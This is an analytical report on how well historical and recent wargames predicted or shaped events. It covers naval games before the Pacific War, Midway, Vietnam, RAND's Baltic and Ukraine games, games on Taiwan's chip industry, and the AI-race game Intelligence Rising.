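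The Navy had already learned from reading Japanese codes that Japan knew the American plan and was practising an effective answer to it, yet it kept the plan. Friedman can't explain why a game persuaded the Navy to change it when the codebreaking had not. An Army officer commented afterwards that the Army had known for years that Manila would fall first. Friedman suspects that secrecy helped, because nobody would have sent such a frank warning to the head of the Navy if it might have become public.

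Soon afterwards the college lost its place in the Chief of Naval Operations' office and became part of the Navy's education system. The Navy stopped asking the college for its views on new warships, for reasons Friedman couldn't discover. The college kept some indirect influence because the War Plans Division accepted only officers who had taken part in the games.

### Was only the kamikaze a surprise?

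Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, later told the college that officers had gamed the war with Japan there so often that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze, the suicide attacks by Japanese pilots. Advocates of wargaming have quoted him ever since, but accounts differ on when he said it. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, gives 1950, while Horwood and Price give October 1960. Logel says Nimitz and the college settled the familiar wording by letter in 1962.

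Taken literally, the remark is false, since the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised almost everyone in the Navy. Curry, a historian who has replayed many old naval games, lists other mismatches between the war and the college's 1936 rules and scenarios. The designers expected one decisive battle between big-gun ships, fought mostly by day under central control. The Pacific war brought many smaller battles dominated by aircraft, and most gunnery actions took place at night. The games also left out convoys and Japan's Long Lance torpedo, and the Navy didn't understand what was hitting its cruisers until 1943.

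Curry acknowledges that a rulebook isn't a record of play, and the game records support the college on two of his points. Friedman, who has read many of the records, found that both sides had aircraft throughout the scenarios and says that night torpedo attacks were almost automatic.

His other observations count against Nimitz's claim. The players expected to fight Japan alone and never considered that an attack on the Philippines might be part of a larger one on Europe's Asian colonies. The designers excluded lucky hits, so no ship in the games could have blown up as the British battlecruiser *Hood* did in 1941. The Americans who played Japan credited it with fanatical bravery but otherwise fought like Americans. They didn't foresee how little the Japanese would do to protect their ships from damage, or that some pilots would deliberately crash into American ships.

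On 2 December 1941, five days before Pearl Harbor, Nimitz made a more modest claim that fits the evidence better. He told that year's graduates that the college had strengthened their reasoning, so they could work separately and still support a general plan. Logel concludes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that the games produced leaders who could win a war "fundamentally different from what they had anticipated".

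### Japan's umpires before Midway

Before Midway, Japanese naval officers had twice changed their plans because of bad wargame results. In September 1941 they gamed the attack on Pearl Harbor. The American side spotted the attackers, broke up both waves of aircraft and sank two Japanese carriers, so the planners moved the approach to the north and added a high-speed dash by night. In February 1942 they gamed an offensive against the British in India, didn't like the outcome and dropped the idea. *Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016) describes both games, then examines the ones that went wrong.

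Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto wanted to seize Midway, an atoll in the central Pacific, and destroy the American carriers when they came to defend it. From 1 to 5 May 1942 his officers played out the operation in a wargame aboard the battleship *Yamato*, with his chief of staff, Matome Ugaki, as chief umpire. When the American carriers appeared earlier than expected and attacked the Japanese carriers from the side, an umpire declared the move impossible and took the American carriers off the board. The officer playing the Americans protested in tears. In another part of the game, bombers from Midway scored nine hits and sank two Japanese carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three and kept *Akagi* afloat, and he later returned a lost carrier to the game to help conquer Fiji.

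On 4 June the American carriers attacked at about the time and place that the umpire had called impossible. Japan lost all four carriers it had sent.

This story only partly supports the conclusion people draw from it, that the game was right and the umpires cheated. Ugaki had some reason to reduce the hits, since bombers flying level at high altitude seldom hit ships. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway didn't hit any of the Japanese carriers, which were sunk by dive-bombers from the American carriers. The account also comes partly from Masatake Okumiya, the umpire Ugaki overruled, and his co-author Mitsuo Fuchida, whom later historians accuse of deliberately misrepresenting the battle. The officer playing the Americans also couldn't have known that the US Navy was reading Japanese messages, which was the main reason the ambush worked.

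Yamamoto took some account of the danger. After the game he asked what the carriers would do if the American fleet caught them while their aircraft were away bombing Midway. An air officer answered with a motto that meant roughly "We'll wipe them out". Yamamoto then ordered Admiral Nagumo, the carrier commander, to keep half of one group of bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes. He gave the order verbally and didn't change the written plan. Hanson reports that historians have suggested Nagumo's failure to follow the order may have contributed more than anything else to the defeat.

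The staff also found that the carriers might be unable to pick up important radio messages, and proposed moving *Yamato* so that it could relay them. Yamamoto refused. Before the battle *Yamato* received a warning that American carriers might be on their way, and Yamamoto kept radio silence because he assumed Nagumo had heard it too. (Two historians of the battle think the carriers' radios were good enough.)

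The Japanese had acted on the September and February games when changing course was easy. By May it was harder, because the American raid on Tokyo had won the Army and the naval staff over to the Midway plan, and Yamamoto's critics had been wrong about Pearl Harbor. Nagumo disliked the plan but said privately that he would rather die at Midway than be called a coward.

### Vietnam, 1964

In 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two games, SIGMA I in April and SIGMA II in September, to explore what would happen if the United States increased military pressure on North Vietnam. In SIGMA II, bombing didn't make the North stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The North's players responded by sending more forces, which left the American side to choose between backing down and fighting a larger war. Hanson names both games among the cases that deserve more study.

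McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, played in the game and saw the result firsthand. Five months later, on 7 February 1965, he recommended a policy of "sustained reprisal" from the air. Regular bombing began in March, and the first Marine combat units landed that month. North Vietnam kept fighting until it won in 1975.

Bundy's memorandum put the policy's odds of success somewhere between 25% and 75%, and argued that it would be worthwhile even if it failed, since nobody could then say that the United States had not tried. He need not have forgotten or disbelieved the game to recommend the policy. A game that shows a policy will probably fail has little effect on someone who already expects that it might and has another reason to adopt it.

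### The Baltic states and Ukraine

In 2014 and 2015 the RAND Corporation ran games in which Russia invaded Estonia and Latvia. RAND reported in 2016 that Russian forces had reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours in every game, and it called for about seven NATO brigades to defend the region. That July NATO agreed to station four battalion-sized groups in Poland and the Baltic states. This was a small fraction of the force RAND wanted, and NATO was already reacting to Russia's seizure of Crimea, so the games explain at most part of the decision.

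Russia has not invaded the Baltic states, so nobody can say whether the 60-hour figure was right, but its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested some of the games' assumptions. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), the people who had designed and run the games said that the Russian army's supply problems, which began almost from the start, made them doubt it could keep up a rapid advance on the Baltic capitals. They also found the army worse trained and equipped than they had expected, and unable to do on a large scale what it had done on a small one in Syria.

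They also gave reasons not to dismiss the games. In the Baltic scenario, the Russians greatly outnumbered the defenders. Russia's leaders expected Ukraine to collapse and didn't prepare for serious resistance, whereas RAND assumed they would prepare properly for a war with NATO. These are reasonable points, though they come from people defending their own work. RAND may have modeled a well-planned attack but overestimated the army carrying it out.

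In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Marine Corps University, which educates American officers, ran a four-day game about the first days of such an invasion. War on the Rocks' *The Wargame Before the War*, by the game's organiser and two of its players, compared the result with the real war on its fifth day and found the two "eerily similar". In both, Russian tanks tried to bypass Kharkiv on their way to the Dnieper River, other forces closed in on Kyiv, and the fastest advance came out of Crimea. The players commanding Russia also held back much of their firepower in the hope of a quick surrender. The real army did the same, which surprised many observers.

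The real air war differed from the game. In the game, Russia concentrated its missiles on Ukraine's air force and air defences, and by the third day it had nearly wiped out the air force and had lost 30 to 40 of its own aircraft. In reality, Russia spread its strikes over many kinds of target, and on the fifth day Ukraine was still flying about 30 missions a day. In both, Russia sent in its army without a long bombing campaign first, but in the game this was partly because of the schedule. The Russian players wanted to bomb for longer, but the game was too short.

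The Russian army's routes were among the easier things to predict. By the time of the game, published satellite pictures had shown where it was gathering, and Ukraine's roads and rivers suggested where it would go next. Whether Ukraine's air defences would survive was harder to foresee and mattered more to the rest of the war. The comparison also stopped on day five. The article predicted that the Russian army would learn from its mistakes and renew its advance, but about five weeks later it had withdrawn from around Kyiv.

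The university had designed the game for teaching, and nobody in government had time to act on it. The article suggests that if the Pentagon or the White House had played it, nothing in the war so far would have shocked them. When the organisers reopened the game that spring, they focused on a national resistance movement in a Ukraine under Russian occupation. The Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* introduces this second game by calling the first "remarkably prescient". Russia never occupied most of the country, and people quote the second game far less than the first.

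### Errors since 1896

Curry reviewed declassified professional games and a few commercial ones, and found serious errors in every period. Under the British Army's 1896 rules for umpires, a frontal cavalry charge against artillery "should not be considered impracticable". In a naval game that British officers played from 1898, a single hit could not destroy a large ship, although three British ships were lost that way at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

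His best evidence comes from the Cold War, because he can compare several games' estimates of the same event. When a Soviet T-62 tank fires at a stationary British Chieftain from 750 metres, the chance that it hits and destroys the Chieftain is 96% in the British Army's desert game, 69% in an American game called Firefight, 50% in a Canadian game and 6% in Dunn Kempf, another American game. At most one of these estimates can be right, and the real disagreement is wider than it looks, because the British figure is for a single shot while the others are for turns of 30 or 40 seconds, which could include several shots.

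Curry also thinks that the games of a Soviet invasion of Western Europe missed the most important fact about it, which is that the Soviet army had too few supply vehicles until the mid-1970s. A tank division then had about 250. By 1980 it had 1,500, and needed over 1,000 tons of supplies a day to attack. Curry calculates that the earlier army would have run out of supplies in three days if NATO had fought, but he found no game from the period that took this into account. Somebody may have spotted the problem at the time, since Curry noticed it while playing a hobby game and many of the official games remain secret. But RAND's experts had to revise their view of Russia's supply system after 2022, so wargamers could plausibly have overlooked it.

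Curry still thinks the games are worth playing. Designing one forces people to set out how a conflict works, and playing one gives leaders practice at making decisions under pressure and seeing the other side's point of view. A game can do this without forecasting correctly, as long as its errors don't teach bad habits. Curry notes that nobody has properly studied whether the 1896 rules contributed to the British Army's poor start in the Boer War three years later.

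His most convincing example is the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit. Its staff re-enacted recent submarine attacks on convoys, worked out where the submarines must have been, and devised tactics for catching them. They taught these to escort commanders, who used them at sea and came back with new evidence, so a mistake in the game could last only a few convoys. Designers of games about future wars or unbuilt technologies get no such corrections.

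### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

One obstacle to counting the successes is that most of the games are missing. Curry found that most of the larger Cold War games were still classified, lost or otherwise unavailable. The Hoover Institution has gathered more than 3,000 items for a public wargaming archive, but by March 2026 it had put only 600 or 700 online.

The games people know about are not a fair sample, because organisers have much more reason to write about successes than failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that events strikingly match ten games out of 100. If organisers publicise eight of those ten and nine of the other 90, the public will hear of 17 games, 47% of which came true, compared with 10% of all the games played.

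Chance can also decide which games people remember. *How Does the Next Great Power Conflict Play Out?* (Lacey, 2019) describes an earlier game by the organiser of the 2022 one. The earlier game assumed, as a starting point and not a forecast, that Russia already controlled the Baltic states and all of Ukraine. If Kyiv had fallen in 2022, somebody would surely have said the game predicted it.

Even with a complete archive, it would be hard to score warnings that people heeded. In the September 1941 game, Japan lost two carriers at Pearl Harbor. It then changed the plan and lost none in the actual attack in December. As a forecast, the game was wrong, though it may have saved the operation. The US Navy likewise never sailed straight for Manila, so nobody knows whether its battleships would have sunk there.

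Later events can also change the verdict on a game. In *Millennium Wars: Ukraine*, a 2003 board game, Russia sends about 150,000 troops and NATO immediately sends as many. Curry, writing in 2020, when the fighting in Ukraine had been small and mostly local, judged the game's scale completely wrong. Two years later Russia invaded with about as many troops as in the game, but NATO sent weapons and no troops.

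The table gives a separate answer to each question and makes no attempt at a total.

| Game | Did events match it? | Did decision-makers act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| US Naval War College, 1919–41 | Partly: right about the importance of carriers, wrong about much of the fighting | Yes, on ship design and training |
| US Naval War College, Big Game of 1933 | Untested, because the Navy dropped the plan | Yes, with a new war plan |
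| Japan on Pearl Harbor, September 1941 | No: Japan lost no carriers after changing its approach | Yes |
| Japan on Midway, May 1942 | Yes on the carrier ambush, no on the bombers from Midway | Barely: one verbal order |
| SIGMA II on Vietnam, September 1964 | Yes: bombing didn't stop the North | No |
| RAND on the Baltic states, published 2016 | Untested, though Ukraine cast doubt on some assumptions | Perhaps: NATO sent a much smaller force than RAND wanted |
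| Marine Corps University on Ukraine, February 2022 | Yes on the ground routes, no on the air war | No: there was no time |

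## What have games about the contest over computer chips shown?

The US Navy could build the ships its games recommended, but no government can act as freely on games about advanced computer chips, because companies in several countries each control a step in production that the others need. Since 2021, research institutes have run several games about what would happen if China threatened the step that takes place in Taiwan.

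Advanced chips run phones, data centres, AI systems and modern weapons. Taipei Times (2022) quotes an American report warning that an adversary able to cut off the supply of these chips "could gain the upper hand in every domain of warfare". Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) explain how the supply came to depend on Taiwan in a RAND report, *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*. Companies such as Apple and Nvidia design chips, and factories called fabs print the circuits onto discs of silicon. Smaller circuits run faster and use less power. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes 92% of the logic chips (the kind that do the computing) with circuits sized ten nanometres or less. Fabs cost too much to attract investors who want quick returns, but TSMC had the support of Taiwan's government. It also makes chips for many companies instead of selling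 its own, and works with each customer from the start of a design.

Taiwan in turn depends on other countries. The United States and Europe own 94% of the intellectual property in high-end chips. Much of the chipmaking equipment comes from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print the smallest circuits. China depends on foreign companies too, with more than 90% of the chips it uses coming from abroad or from foreign companies' factories in China, according to a 2020 figure in the Taipei Times.

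### Three teams and a corrupted program

*When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes a game that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, ran online in April 2021. Thirty people from government, industry and civil society formed teams for the United States, China and Taiwan. The scenario began in January 2025, just after a political crisis over American support for Taiwan. Three TSMC plants stopped work because the code for making their most advanced chips was corrupt, and nobody knew whether a fault or a cyberattack was to blame. Production halted for two months, causing a global chip shortage.

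The teams played four turns, each representing a year. Actions could be diplomatic, informational, military, economic or civil, and for each one a team named a target and the effect it wanted. China's team could, for example, launch a cyberattack on the air filters at a TSMC plant to stop it making two-nanometre chips. The white cell decided the results under rules it had written, then adjusted five indices: public sentiment, technology levels, companies' financial health, chip output and demand. Random events represented governments and companies that had no team.

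*TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* (Zafar) quotes CNAS's account of what the teams did. Taiwan's team tried to make the United States and China more dependent on TSMC and to give European countries a stake in it. China's team offered access to its markets, money for joint research and incentives for foreign experts. It also kept up restrictions on Taiwan's farm exports and tourism, and bought shares in TSMC and ASML. It used its armed forces mainly to support these measures or distract from them. The American team asked Taiwan to share technology and put advanced plants abroad, but the talks failed and worsened relations. According to *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (Barnes, 2022), the American team also wanted to move Taiwanese engineers to the United States, which Taiwan's team resisted because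 it feared a brain drain.

CNAS (2022) reported four main findings from the game. Taiwan wants to stay dominant in chips because it regards the industry as a "silicon shield" that gives other countries a reason to protect it. China would probably try to gain control of the industry through pressure short of war. Neither the United States nor Taiwan could stop this pressure alone. American and Taiwanese interests also differ enough for China to exploit the gap.

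The players had little chance to disprove the last of these, because the game's rules made joint actions more likely to succeed than solo ones. The finding therefore partly repeats what the designers had assumed. The assumption may be realistic, but the game is not evidence for it. The finding about differing interests is better supported, because players who were supposed to be on the same side couldn't agree. But CNAS ran the game only once, and one failed negotiation is compatible with a chance of success as high as 95%, by the calculation given earlier for runs without a treaty. CNAS called the result "merely indicative" and added research on how the three governments really behave.

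### An exercise without an opponent

RAND's tabletop exercise, part of a study completed in August 2022, had only a Blue side. Its players came from the executive branch, Congress and industries that use chips, and were split into three groups. The white cell scripted the actions of China, Taiwan and all other parties, because the aim was to show the players the problem rather than test them against an opponent. Both scenarios opened in 2025 with China demanding unification, inspecting all ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan, and forbidding Taiwan to sell high-end chips to the United States.

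In the first scenario, Taiwan gives in after a year. China takes over the fabs, raising its share of high-end production from 2% to 43%, and skilled workers start to leave the island. The government players wanted to act at once to protect intellectual property and limit dealings with the captured companies, but the industry players wanted to carry on as before. They thought Washington's reaction threatened their business more than Chinese ownership did. They also opposed making it easier for Taiwanese engineers to emigrate, because the plants they relied on would lose workers.

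In the second scenario, Taiwan refuses to unify but tries to placate Beijing by halting exports of high-end chips to every country. China responds by cutting off most of the island's fuel, and the factories stop. This time the industry players wanted the government to ration the remaining chips. Some officials proposed stockpiling chips or recycling old ones, but neither would help much, because companies design each advanced chip for a particular product. Martin and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace Taiwan's output, and they call that estimate optimistic.

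The exercise produced no good short-term response. Blue could accept China's terms or support Taiwan through what would probably be a worldwide depression. The report says the results were not definitive, and much of their bleakness came from the game's design. The organisers had ruled out war, and nobody can build a fab during a crisis, so the players had almost no way to succeed. RAND learned how little the players knew, as many were surprised by the degree of dependence on Taiwan, and the government players' first request was for more analysis.

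Taiwan's behaviour in the second scenario is also doubtful. RAND's script has Taiwan cut off the countries that might rescue it before China has stopped any factories. People playing Taiwan in the CNAS game did nearly the opposite, and tried to give as many countries as possible a reason to care about TSMC. The comparison is loose, because the CNAS players weren't under a quarantine.

### When the gas runs low

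*Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington institute, describes "Energy Siege", an exercise FDD held in summer 2025 with a centre at Taiwan's National Chengchi University. Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy. It generates almost half its electricity from liquefied natural gas and can store only a few weeks' supply of the gas. China, Taiwan, the United States and Japan were each represented by a team, and a fifth team represented Australia, Britain and the European Union.

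China's team began by pressing Qatar to delay gas shipments, spreading rumours of blackouts and sending coast guard ships on patrol. The American team, which was modelling a Trump-style administration, offered to supply the missing gas in exchange for Taiwanese investment in the United States. The organisers then split the story into two versions, one in which the US Navy escorted gas tankers and one in which Washington ruled out escorts.

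In the version with escorts, gas stocks still ran low. Taiwan's players halved electricity generation, protected homes and essential services, and suspended most industrial use. By the seventh day, they expected to be preparing to shut export industries. In the version without escorts, they planned to cut industrial power by at least 5% if their own coast guard couldn't bring the ships in, and eventually had to choose between supplying homes and hospitals and supplying the chip plants. The early cut was deeper in the version with more American help, which is a reason not to use the exercise to estimate how quickly the plants would close.

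FDD's headline figure, that cutting gas imports to a trickle would halve the grid's capacity, comes from the share of gas in Taiwan's electricity supply and didn't require a game. RAND's script had also used a fuel cut to close the fabs three years earlier, and in models for another blockade game, described in CSIS's *Report Launch*, Taiwan held out worst when it relied most heavily on gas. FDD's players added the view that lost chip production was the most likely trigger for wider foreign intervention. If they are right, shutting down the chip industry to protect Taiwan's people might also bring help from abroad.

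Before play, participants scored a list of possible Chinese actions. The Taiwanese players tended to rate their country as less vulnerable and more resilient than the foreign players did, and FDD concludes that they underestimated the danger. But the Taiwanese group included specialists in the island's energy system, and no one knows the correct scores, so the foreign players may have been wrong instead. The list had at least 17 actions with five scores each, and among 85 comparisons, about four would look statistically significant by chance. FDD describes more than four differences, so the two groups probably did disagree, though some of the individual differences may be due to chance.

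### Would China take Taiwan for its chips?

The Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary*, a response to the CNAS report, argues that CNAS exaggerated the importance of chips to Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party wanted Taiwan long before TSMC was founded in 1987, for reasons that include an unfinished civil war and the party's claim to legitimacy. According to the article, Xi Jinping almost certainly wouldn't accept Taiwan's permanent separation in return for a reliable supply of advanced chips. Bonny Lin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies also told Barnes she doubted that chips would be among the top three factors in a decision to use force.

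The CNAS game couldn't show whether chips are the Chinese government's top priority. Its organisers wanted to know how China could gain control of Taiwan's chip industry, and they gave each team its objectives, so a China team would go after chips whatever the real government's priorities were.

The institute also criticizes CNAS for not explaining how pressure short of war would give China control. China's record with such methods is mixed. Its economic punishment of Australia backfired, and Taiwan's voters twice elected Tsai Ing-wen as president despite Beijing's efforts. *Silicon Hegemon* (Erickson, 2023) later examined whether China could take over the industry without invading, and FDD's exercise offers a possible mechanism, an energy squeeze. That could stop the fabs, but running them would be harder. In RAND's first scenario, China acquires the fabs peacefully but still starts to lose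 the engineers and foreign designs they need.

The objection is weaker against the RAND and FDD scenarios, because in them China acts to get Taiwan, and the rest of the world loses its chips as a consequence.

### What has happened since

None of the crises in these games has occurred, so the games' findings about a crisis are untested. This doesn't count against the games, because the designers weren't forecasting the crises. Some of the games' other ideas can be compared with events, but the comparison has to allow for how familiar those ideas already were.

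| Idea | Familiar before the game? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The world relies on Taiwan for advanced chips (all three) | Yes | Still true |
| The United States achieves little by acting alone (CNAS) | Yes | Partly right |
| Taiwan resists moving its best production abroad (CNAS) | Yes, as part of the "silicon shield" | Partly right |
| Companies and officials want different things (RAND) | Probably | Right |
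| China gains control of the industry without a war (CNAS) | Yes | Hasn't happened |
| A fuel shortage closes the fabs (FDD) | Yes, from RAND's exercise | Untested |

ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute, had already made the case for working with allies in September 2020, when it wrote that no single nation could afford to go it alone in chips. CNAS compared Taiwan's strategy to trading oil for security, but an article from June 2020, quoted by Defense Priorities, had already likened control of chipmaking to control of oil. A week before CNAS published, President Biden urged Congress to pay for American fabs and pointed out that Taiwan made 90% of the most advanced chips. Congress passed the CHIPS Act, with $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, that July. The game may have strengthened the argument, but Congress was already considering the bills.

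On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips, the machines for making them and related technical help. Weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said such controls could be a "new strategic asset", according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. The CNAS and RAND designers had worried about the United States losing its own supply of chips, but the government used its control over other steps in chip production to deny chips to China. RAND also recommended heavy regulation of equipment sales to China, coordinated with allies. Its report came out in March 2023, after both the CHIPS Act and the controls, so the published version can't have influenced either.

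The effects of the real US export controls give some support to CNAS's view that acting alone works poorly. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that toolmakers in third countries had used the American restrictions to win Chinese customers. CNAS's Becca Wasser said the US team's solo efforts in the game "fell flat", but that would be too strong a description of the real policy. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (Ezell, August 2024) put Chinese companies about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the best logic chips. The controls may explain part of that gap, although China was behind before they began.

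By late 2026 American policy on AI chips was moving in two directions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that officials licensed the sale of those chips between December 2025 and May 2026, though the records list them as approved, not shipped. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export-control bureau had pressed staff to speed up approvals. On 16 November the same bureau announced limits on selling AI chips to outside data centres that Chinese companies might use. It also began requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). In a game, a US team with one agreed objective would be unlikely to do both. RAND's use of separate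 groups for officials and companies comes closer to how such a policy arises.

The designers of the earlier games largely missed China's use of export controls on raw materials. In 2024 China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers use, to the United States. It restricted exports of some rare earths in April 2025 and widened those controls in October. After a summit between Xi and Trump, it suspended the metals ban and the October rare-earth controls. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions, but only until January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A ban on exports for American military use stayed in force throughout.

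CNAS's model gave extra weight to a different material, Japan's photoresists (light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits). CNAS's China team made access to Chinese supply chains conditional, which was the closest any player came to withholding China's raw materials. RAND's organisers reversed the threat by suggesting that Blue might block China's supply of raw materials. FDD's facilitator named rare earths as a likely next step for China, but China had already restricted some by then.

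### The teams that weren't there

TSMC had picked a site in Arizona by June 2020, ten months before CNAS's players failed to agree on advanced plants outside Taiwan. The first Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024, using a process a generation behind TSMC's best in Taiwan. CNAS was therefore right that the newest production would stay in Taiwan. But its game had a Taiwan team that wanted to protect the island and no TSMC team to show why a company might want to build abroad anyway, such as to keep American customers and collect subsidies.

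Building chip plants abroad has not ended the dependence on Taiwan. Martin and colleagues noted that TSMC was bringing workers from Taiwan because it couldn't find enough in Arizona. CNAS (2026) reported in May that companies still saw manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck for AI chips, and quoted a Broadcom executive who said TSMC was hitting its limits.

The Dutch and Japanese governments matter because their companies make tools that China can't easily replace. In 2023 both joined the United States in restricting exports of some of those tools. CNAS included ASML and Japanese photoresists in its model but gave neither government a team, so when China's players bought shares in ASML, no Dutch team could try to block the sale. Japan had a team in FDD's exercise, but the Netherlands and South Korea didn't, and the American players simply announced a joint statement with all three about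 chipmaking tools.

RAND acknowledged that its game had no allied players and thought that including them might not have changed the available responses. That is plausible for a crisis lasting weeks, because a Dutch player couldn't have produced a fab in that time either. It is much less plausible for a contest lasting years, where the main question is whether allies will give up sales to China. The result then depends heavily on the odds that each ally will agree, as in the invented export ban at the start of this report. If the allies have no team, the white cell sets those odds without hearing their arguments.

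Adding a team for every government and company would create a different problem, because Armstrong found role-playing most suitable for conflicts between two parties. Organisers could instead play the American request to the Dutch government as a separate negotiation, with ASML's managers present. They could repeat it with different people and use the results to set the odds in the main game.

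## What happens when people play out a race to advanced AI?

The designers of the chip games could look up who makes chips and how. In a game about advanced AI, the players compete for a technology that nobody has built, so the designers must also decide when it arrives, what it can do and whether its owners can control it. Those assumptions can determine the outcome before play begins.

The best-documented of these games is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017 as free role play. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Intelligence Rising*, its early players could take the roles of a wide range of powerful figures and do whatever they liked. The designers gave the game fixed rules in 2019. They built it mainly to teach the risks of advanced AI, and later used past games as evidence of how a race might go.

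### The rules

Four teams represent the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet (Google's owner) and China's Tencent. Most teams have two or three people, and a full game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances have to come before others. The tree has two lanes of four levels each, one for language and understanding the world and one for learning by trial and error. At the top is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either AGI, which here means a system that pursues goals on its own, or a collection of AI services that can do the same range of work.

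A facilitator does the white cell's job and keeps score of each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, which are roughly its influence, military strength, and ability to hack and resist hacking. A separate score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10.

Each turn represents two years, in which a team takes two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects. A policy action can be anything the players think of, but a government limited to two has to ignore most of its problems. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others are doing, and they can keep their actions or their research secret.

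### One turn

The turn described here combines moves that the facilitators describe as typical. It starts with the American government's players asking Alphabet's players to develop autonomous weapons, and Alphabet's players asking for lighter regulation in return. The players for the Chinese government and Tencent have already moved to the same table and are planning together, though nobody told them to.

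When the teams commit to their actions, Alphabet publicly promises not to advance its research until the safety work is finished, and opens research centres in Europe and Africa to attract more staff. But it secretly uses most of its research capacity to try to reach the next level. The US government grants more visas to AI researchers and uses its other action to try to win the next election. China's government invests in chip factories and secretly orders a cyber operation to copy Alphabet's work, while Tencent pays for university scholarships and recruits through its video games.

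The facilitator rolls dice for the research and the break-in. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an earlier version in which a team rolled one die for each unit of AI talent on a project, which is why players fight over researchers. If both rolls succeed, Alphabet reaches the next level and China gets a copy of the work. Alphabet has then broken its promise and lost its lead, and the US government doesn't know about either.

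Finally, the facilitator describes the new state of the world. AI products bring "concerns", such as disinformation or unemployment, that lower global stability unless a team deals with them. The United States holds an election after every second turn. The facilitator rolls dice to decide the winner, taking into account factors such as civil unrest and the economy.

### What happened in 43 games

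Three of the designers, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes the patterns they noticed.

Theft was one of the most common moves. Teams stole research secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Late in a game, one side often led in research while the other led in cyber power. A successful break-in could then wipe out the research lead in the last few minutes, when it was too late to respond.

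The teams usually split into national blocs. Chinese companies worked with their government almost as one team, while American companies wanted something in return for cooperating and often deceived their government. As the most advanced AI came closer, governments tried to take over the companies or partner with them. In the American partnerships, the companies usually kept the final say over whether to release the AI.

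Often more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. By then, companies that had lectured governments about safety for several turns had usually neglected it themselves, so they hurried to catch up or tried to get governments to pay for it. The facilitators almost always asked a team that was about to release its AI whether it wanted to wait, but no team delayed because of safety concerns.

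In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader, sometimes with a cyber operation and sometimes with military force. In a few games, somebody used nuclear weapons. Taiwan came up often, and in about a third of the most recent games, China invaded it and seized TSMC's plants because it needed computing power. This slowed Western companies but rarely decided the race.

Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Results were best when teams started cooperating early, built trust and agreed on ways to check each other's work. A few groups stopped development before reaching the top of the tree, which often prevented a catastrophe. Even when an agreement held, the facilitator typically rolled a die to decide whether the finished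 AI was safe.

### What came from the rules

The three facilitators designed the game, ruled on the moves and wrote the paper with a fourth author, who led their discussions. Record forms survive for 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators had also written client reports for about a quarter of the games, but for many they relied on memory alone. They had traded lessons with one another for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. They acknowledge most of this, but they don't give counts, so a reader can't tell whether "quite a few games" means six or twenty.

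Some of the patterns come at least partly from the rules. The facilitators say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so their finding that governments were slow and reactive partly reflects that design. They also report that China could nationalise its companies more easily than the United States, but an American team that tried it had to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or the courts.

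Turn length affects the finding that several teams arrive together. If one company is 18 months ahead of another, both can still reach the top of the tree in the same two-year turn. In reality, 18 months might be long enough for the leader to use its AI to pull further ahead.

In the game, it is dangerous for several teams to reach advanced AI together because each team rolls separately for safety and a single failure causes disaster. If each AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rolls are independent, the world has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster with one AI, 64% with two and 51% with three. That may be a good model of the real danger, but it comes from the designers' rules rather than from anything the players discovered.

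The moderator's rulings also affect the results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Many critics of the chip games would dispute that. The ruling also came before China's players had decided anything about Taiwan, so it reflects what the moderator thought China would do.

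### What came from the players

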